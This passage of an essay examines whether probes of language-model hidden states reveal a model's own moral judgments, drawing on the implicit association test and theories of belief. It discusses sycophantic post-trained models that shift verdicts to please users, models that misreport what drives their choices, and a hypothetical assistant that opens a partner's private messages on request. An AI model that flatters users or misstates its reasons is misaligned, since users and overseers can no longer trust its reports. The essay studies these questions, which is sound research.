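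Reasoning can also change the results. Apsel and Jones ran the word association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. Average bias fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1 but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. It was also lower in OpenAI's o3 (0.13) than in GPT-4.1 (0.41), but these are different models. Reasoning didn't produce a similar reduction for words like "cause", so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead let some models recognise a social stereotype and avoid it. The scores would be the same whether a model was editing its answer or thinking it through.

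### How far the analogy goes

The word association tests are closer to the IAT than probes are, because they record behaviour. A probe differs from the IAT in several ways:

| | IAT | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers record | How quickly a person presses keys | A model's hidden states |
| How they get a score | A fixed formula | Weights fitted to labels they chose |
| Repeating the same test | Scores vary a lot | Scores barely vary |
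| Usual comparison | Many people | Many cases in one model |
| Testing the cause | They can't directly set an association | They can change the hidden states |

Reading hidden states avoids some of the IAT's problems. A model can't get tired or press the wrong key, and the same text gives nearly the same readout each time. But the readout can still change when someone rewords the story.

Fitting a moral probe to labels creates a problem the IAT doesn't have. Psychologists choose the IAT's categories and words, but they don't adjust its scoring formula to reproduce people's questionnaire answers. A moral probe is more like an IAT whose scoring someone has tuned to match a particular group's opinions.

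The greatest advantage of studying models is that researchers can intervene on a model's internal states. Sun and colleagues took the state produced by one phrase and inserted it into a model while it read another, which psychologists can't do with a human mind. The result counted against the most obvious explanation of their own behavioural data.

Psychologists and researchers who probe language models can both be tempted to trust the less direct measure more. The first sin in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* is confusing measures with the things they are supposed to measure. Calling a test "implicit" doesn't establish that it detects an implicit attitude, and the same applies to calling a probe's score an "internal judgment".

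All three interpretations of the IAT apply to the case of the householder who closed the door on the salesman. If the probe's score suggests that closing the door was wrong and the model answers that it wasn't, the model may contain two competing evaluations, somewhat like a person with divided beliefs. It may have one evaluation that it softens when it answers. Or it may associate closed doors with rudeness without using that association to judge the case. The gap between the readout and the answer could be the same size under all three interpretations, so we can't use the gap to determine which of the two, if either, is the model's real judgment.

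## What would make a readout the model's own judgment

Since the gap alone can't settle the matter, anyone who favours the readout over the stated verdict needs an argument. The usual one, written out in full, goes like this:

1. Some hidden state in the model tracks whether an act is morally wrong.
2. That state forms before any pressure on what to say takes effect.
3. When the state and the stated verdict differ, the verdict is the distorted one.
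4. So the state is the model's real judgment.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. A smoke detector in an attic reacts to smoke before anyone in the house speaks, and politeness doesn't affect its reading. If the people downstairs say there is no fire, the detector may be right, but its reading still isn't what they believe. Likewise, a hidden state could contain accurate information about wrongness that the rest of the model never uses. The argument needs a further premise about what the model does with the state, and the stated premises have problems of their own.

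### Wrongness or what people condemn

Many other properties correlate with wrongness in the cases researchers can label, as they do with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace the problem to the test sets, which have to consist of settled facts. For factual claims, researchers can partly solve this by including common misconceptions and checking whether the probe tracks truth or popular opinion. They can't build the same test for morality, because it would need acts that most people accept but everyone agrees are wrong, which is a contradiction.

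A substitute is to use fiction, such as a story about a village where everyone admires a man for beating his servants. A probe for local disapproval should give the beating a low score, and a probe for wrongness should give it a high one. But this test can't distinguish a probe for wrongness from a probe for what present-day readers would condemn.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probes and steering vectors target statistics linked to a model's answers rather than concepts. If so, a readout of 0.85 for "wrong" reflects which answers tend to accompany the model's hidden state. A mismatch between the readout and the stated verdict would then be a difference between two sets of possible answers, neither of which reflects a moral concept.

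A defender can reply that some probes are better than others. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several on 16 models. Probes that only sorted statements into two classes did well on the last token but much worse when they had to use every token, so they had probably learned stand-ins for truth. Probes with more than two classes did substantially better. Steering along the truth direction from one of them had an effect of 0.439 on the paper's normalised scale, compared with 0.155 for the weakest method. A probe's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing better to find. Together with the OLMo probe's success on new types of moral story, this makes it reasonable to think that some hidden states track wrongness or something close to it. But the defender needs to show that they track wrongness itself, because they might instead track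 what people condemn, which is very close to it.

### Pressure already in the hidden state

Research on how models process factual statements gives some support to the claim about timing. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that read layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and predicted with 94% accuracy whether unambiguous statements were true. They conclude that the model determines truth in its early to middle layers. If moral evaluation works the same way, it happens well before the model produces a word.

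But even a state that forms in an early layer can already be affected by the pressure, because post-training changes the hidden states too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training makes the directions for sycophancy less similar to those for other kinds of truth, and that probes carry over between them less well. A probe trained on ordinary facts may therefore work worst in conversations where a post-trained model flatters its user. The user's wishes are also part of the prompt, and attention can mix them into the hidden states from the first layer onwards.

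The defender can drop the claim about timing and say only that the state doesn't respond to the pressure. This premise is better because researchers can test it by varying what the user hopes to hear and checking whether the verdict changes while the readout stays the same. It also avoids assuming that an early state has more authority than a late one. It is unclear why it would, since people don't usually think that someone's first reaction to a story is more truly theirs than the view they reach after thinking it over.

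### Reasons to doubt the report

Post-training, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. The usual ways of getting honest reports from people don't work on models either. One of these pays someone for a forecast x between 0 and 1:

payment = 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens, and 1 − x² if it doesn't

A person who is 70% sure earns 0.79 on average by reporting 0.70 but only about 0.73 by reporting 0.95, so an honest report earns more. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money.

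But the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence of distortion. Probes make mistakes too, and the whistleblower experiment found inflated praise in a model's ratings but little hidden malice. The defender could limit the premise to cases where the verdict changes with the user's hopes though nothing relevant has changed. In those cases, pressure clearly distorts at least one of the verdicts.

One difficulty with this reply is that the best evidence that a verdict is distorted will often include another stated verdict, which could be used instead of the readout. For example, if a model answers "wrong" when the user seems neutral and "acceptable" when the user wants reassurance, the neutral answer reveals the distortion without a probe.

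### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein supply the missing premise about what the model does with the state. They list four conditions under which an internal representation counts as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | For beliefs about facts | For moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readouts are mostly right about things the model should know | Only clear cases have agreed answers |
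| Coherence | Scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1, and rewording doesn't matter | Scores for "wrong" and "permissible" add up to 1 |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for cities, numbers and people | One way of decoding works for theft, betrayal and cruelty |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | The model relies on it for advice, blame and choices |

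*Accuracy* is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker knows whether it is raining, but not that they are right about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein would also leave "humans have free will" out of a test set, since nobody can score the answers. Contested moral cases have to be left out for the same reason. A researcher can keep clear cases, such as torturing an animal for fun, which are the moral equivalent of whether it is raining. Even then, the score measures agreement with people, and philosophers dispute whether moral claims can be true at all.

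One could instead ask whether the model's judgments are reasonable, given the text it learned from. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this standard for facts because reasonableness is harder to test than truth and because success comes from true beliefs. For morality, the point about success counts against treating the readout as the model's own judgment. Knowing what people condemn helps a model predict text and please raters, so if we attribute to the model whatever representation best explains its performance, we will be attributing a representation of public opinion.

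*Coherence* is easier to apply to moral judgments, since we can test it without knowing which judgments are right. If a probe gives 0.8 to "closing the door was wrong" and 0.6 to "closing the door was permissible", the scores add up to 1.4 instead of 1, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of distance for factual statements. Sets of scores were rarely exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments.

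If a readout gives high wrongness scores to both telling a secret and keeping it, that isn't a contradiction, because a philosopher who believes in genuine dilemmas can hold that both are wrong. Coherence alone is also weak evidence that a readout is the model's own judgment, as the failures of label-free probes showed.

*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A direction that flips with the topic would count as a different method. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition largely because it would let researchers read beliefs on subjects where they have no labels. Separate directions for cruelty and unfairness can still meet the condition, as long as the model combines them into an overall evaluation that a single probe can read. A direction can also be too uniform if it covers rudeness and imprudence too, as the attention heads did in Liga and colleagues'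 experiment.

To illustrate *use*, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. A researcher shifts its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that belief. In a moral version, the researcher would shift the state for an act from wrong to permissible and check whether this changes how much the model blames the person, whether it suggests an apology and whether it agrees to help. If only the answer word changes, the researcher may just have made that word more likely.

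Whether a model uses an internal state as a moral judgment is hard to test because the model's outputs depend on its goals as well as its beliefs. A model trained to reassure and a model trained to be frank could make the same moral judgment and give opposite answers. A model may therefore be using the state even when its verdict contradicts the readout, provided the state affects other outputs in the way a judgment would.

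### Fit in place of accuracy

On contested cases, a workable replacement for accuracy is how well the readout fits the model's other judgments and choices. A researcher could take 300 contested acts and collect the model's stated verdict, its readout and a set of related outputs. These might include which of two acts the model ranks as worse, what it advises afterwards and whether it will help someone do the act. The readout's contribution is then

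added fit = accuracy of predictions from verdict and readout − accuracy of predictions from verdict alone

If the verdict alone predicts 80% of the related outputs, and the verdict and readout together predict 88%, the readout adds 8 percentage points. If the readout adds nothing, there is little reason to call it the model's judgment, however well it matches Reddit votes.

This measure favours the verdict, because the verdict and the related outputs come from the same post-training. A model that always flatters its users will be very consistent, so the related outputs should include some where flattery gains nothing, such as comparisons between two acts by strangers. A model with consistent but cruel views would also score well, which is appropriate if we want to know what the model judges, not whether the judgment is good. The clear cases are still needed as a first test, since without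 them we would have no reason to think that the score concerns morality.

No one seems to have run this test on moral readouts. The closest study, Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), is about truth. It applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, using linear probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. Large models separated true statements from false ones well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging and argue that they fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes.

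This is a good reason to take the idea of factual beliefs in models seriously, but much of it doesn't transfer to moral judgments. The accuracy result depends on statements with known answers. The uniformity result depends on training data from many subjects, which is a problem for contested moral cases, where researchers want a readout because they have no agreed labels.

### What philosophers mean by belief

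Whether a representation that passes these tests is a belief also depends on what beliefs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are morally wrong and tells no one. *Representationalists* can easily explain this belief, because they hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it in the mind that is available for reasoning and planning, whether or not the person ever expresses it. Probes are attractive on this view because they seem to read the representation directly. But representationalists also require the representation to play the right role, so decoding it isn't enough to establish a belief.

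They can also allow for conflicting beliefs. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments that may contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street and the nearby railroad were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. Such beliefs can guide behaviour on different occasions without the person noticing the conflict. On this account, a readout and an answer could both reflect real judgments that influence different outputs.

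*Dispositionalists* think that a belief is a pattern in how someone tends to act, think and react. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when they say something insightful than when other students do. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes what she argues or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after printing. If someone asks whether that computer is "really" stable, he thinks we should describe when it crashes.

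The inner workings matter much less on this view. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who talk about the beer in the fridge, go to the fridge when they want a beer, and are surprised to find none there. He would say they believe there is beer in the fridge, whatever is inside their heads. A probe's score would count only as evidence about what a model is disposed to do.

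*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has a belief if attributing it makes sense of the system's behaviour. If a woman is boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, for example, we can explain this by saying she believes a hurricane is coming. If two incompatible attributions explain the behaviour equally well, Dennett and Davidson accept that there may be no fact about which is correct.

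| Account | What a gap between probe and answer could mean |
|---|---|
| Representationalism | The model has a judgment that its answer leaves out, or two judgments, if it uses the state |
| Dispositionalism | The answer stands unless the rest of the model's behaviour is divided, which makes it an in-between case |
| Interpretationism | The model holds whichever judgment better predicts its behaviour, and possibly neither |

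### One state behind many answers

Researchers can test the interpretationist idea without looking inside a model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. In Werewolf, a model might have to estimate the probability that a player is the werewolf, accept or refuse a bet on it, and decide whether to vote that player out.

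They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. The stated probability varies around z, and each yes-or-no choice follows

log-odds of choosing yes = a + b × log-odds of z

where b is positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. If a model's answers had nothing to do with each other, this would fail.

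For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

The stated probability alone was also a good measure of z. In the best models, it had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This counts against a general distrust of what models report.

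A model can also give answers that seem to conflict while z stays the same. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 if not. The bet is worth taking when 4z > 1 − z, which means z > 0.20. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of probabilities. They seemed to have one degree of belief but different thresholds for acting on it. Similarly, a model could evaluate an act as moderately wrong but answer "acceptable" because it has a high threshold for condemning people.

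These results don't settle the question for moral readouts, because the cases had factual outcomes and gave the models little reason to please anyone. Smolin and Wilder also inferred z from the answers, so their method would miss a judgment that never affected any answer. Dispositionalists and interpretationists wouldn't call such a judgment a belief, but some representationalists might.

The study also makes it harder to say what counts as "the model's own judgment", because a judgment can depend partly on the reasoning the model wrote in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written.

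Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked whether models can also report the reasons behind their choices. Four families of models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two options with four attributes, rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every pair involved a trade-off. From 400 such problems per theme, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

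log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × A's advantage on that attribute)

Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy and 1.5 for safety, and drug A is two levels more effective and one level safer than drug B. Efficacy contributes 2.0 to A's advantage and safety contributes 1.5, so efficacy affects the choice more, even though the model gives more weight to each level of safety.

The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute a model named as most important matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. The match ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software choices to 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy choices. The models picked an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

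Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning priorities that are stable enough to predict choices but that the model can describe only in part. The mismatch may make models look worse at reporting their reasons than they are, because the main driver is estimated with a simplified formula, and two attributes can contribute almost equally. Still, it suggests treating a verdict and its explanation separately. When a model calls an act acceptable "because nobody was hurt", the verdict may fit its other choices well even if harm had little influence on those choices.

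### A readout that nothing else follows

Suppose a man asks a model whether it is acceptable to read his partner's messages without telling her. A probe that has passed every control gives the act a readout of 0.90 for "wrong". The model answers that it is acceptable in his situation. Later, as an assistant on the couple's shared tablet, the model opens the messages when he asks and advises another user to do the same.

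Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes because her conduct conflicts with what she says. In Schwitzgebel's survey of the debate, Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that she believes what she sincerely judges. Gendler calls the automatic reactions *aliefs*, to distinguish them from beliefs. David Hunter holds that she believes what her conduct reflects, and Brie Gertler thinks people like her hold both beliefs. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that confidence changes with context, as when someone who says death isn't bad trembles once it is near.

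The model's case is different because its words and conduct agree, and only the probe's readout differs. Whether we go by considered statements or by conduct, we would conclude that the model judges the act acceptable. Schwitzgebel, who argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that believing something requires living accordingly, would have even less reason to rely on the probe.

The most promising argument for treating a readout as the model's own judgment is the comparison with the Muscovite, whose words and conduct also agree with each other but not with his hidden belief. We take that belief seriously because he disapproves in private and would speak up if it were safe. The equivalent test for a model is to remove whatever it gains by agreeing with the user and see whether its stated verdict then matches the readout.

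| Possible explanation | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| The model judges the act wrong but withholds this | When the user has no preferred answer, its verdicts and choices come to match the readout |
| The model judges the act acceptable, and the readout tracks what others condemn | Verdicts and choices stay the same, and shifting the state changes only its predictions of how people would react |
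| The model has two judgments | Some tasks, such as ranking acts from bad to worse, follow the readout, while advice and choices follow the answer |
| The model has no judgment about this act | New wordings or fresh reasoning keep reversing the verdict and the choices |

Without evidence for one of the other rows, the best explanation is that the model judges the act acceptable. This accounts for everything the model does. It also leaves a plausible source for the readout, since training on human text would teach a model that people condemn this sort of snooping. The explanation that the model secretly thinks the act is wrong needs an extra assumption about why that judgment never has any effect.

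The evidence could also be mixed. Schwitzgebel describes someone who happily fills her shopping cart with candy, never regrets it, and admits that she should eat better only on the rare occasions when she reflects. He doubts that she fully believes she should. A model that opened the messages but sometimes added that the partner deserved to know would be a similar in-between case. An accurate report would list when the disapproval appears and when it doesn't.

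The model may also have no judgment here at all. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do have internal representations of the world by the standards of the leading theories. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. If the verdict on the messages changed with every rewording, the model could have no view on whether the man did wrong, even if it represented privacy, betrayal and what most people would say about both.
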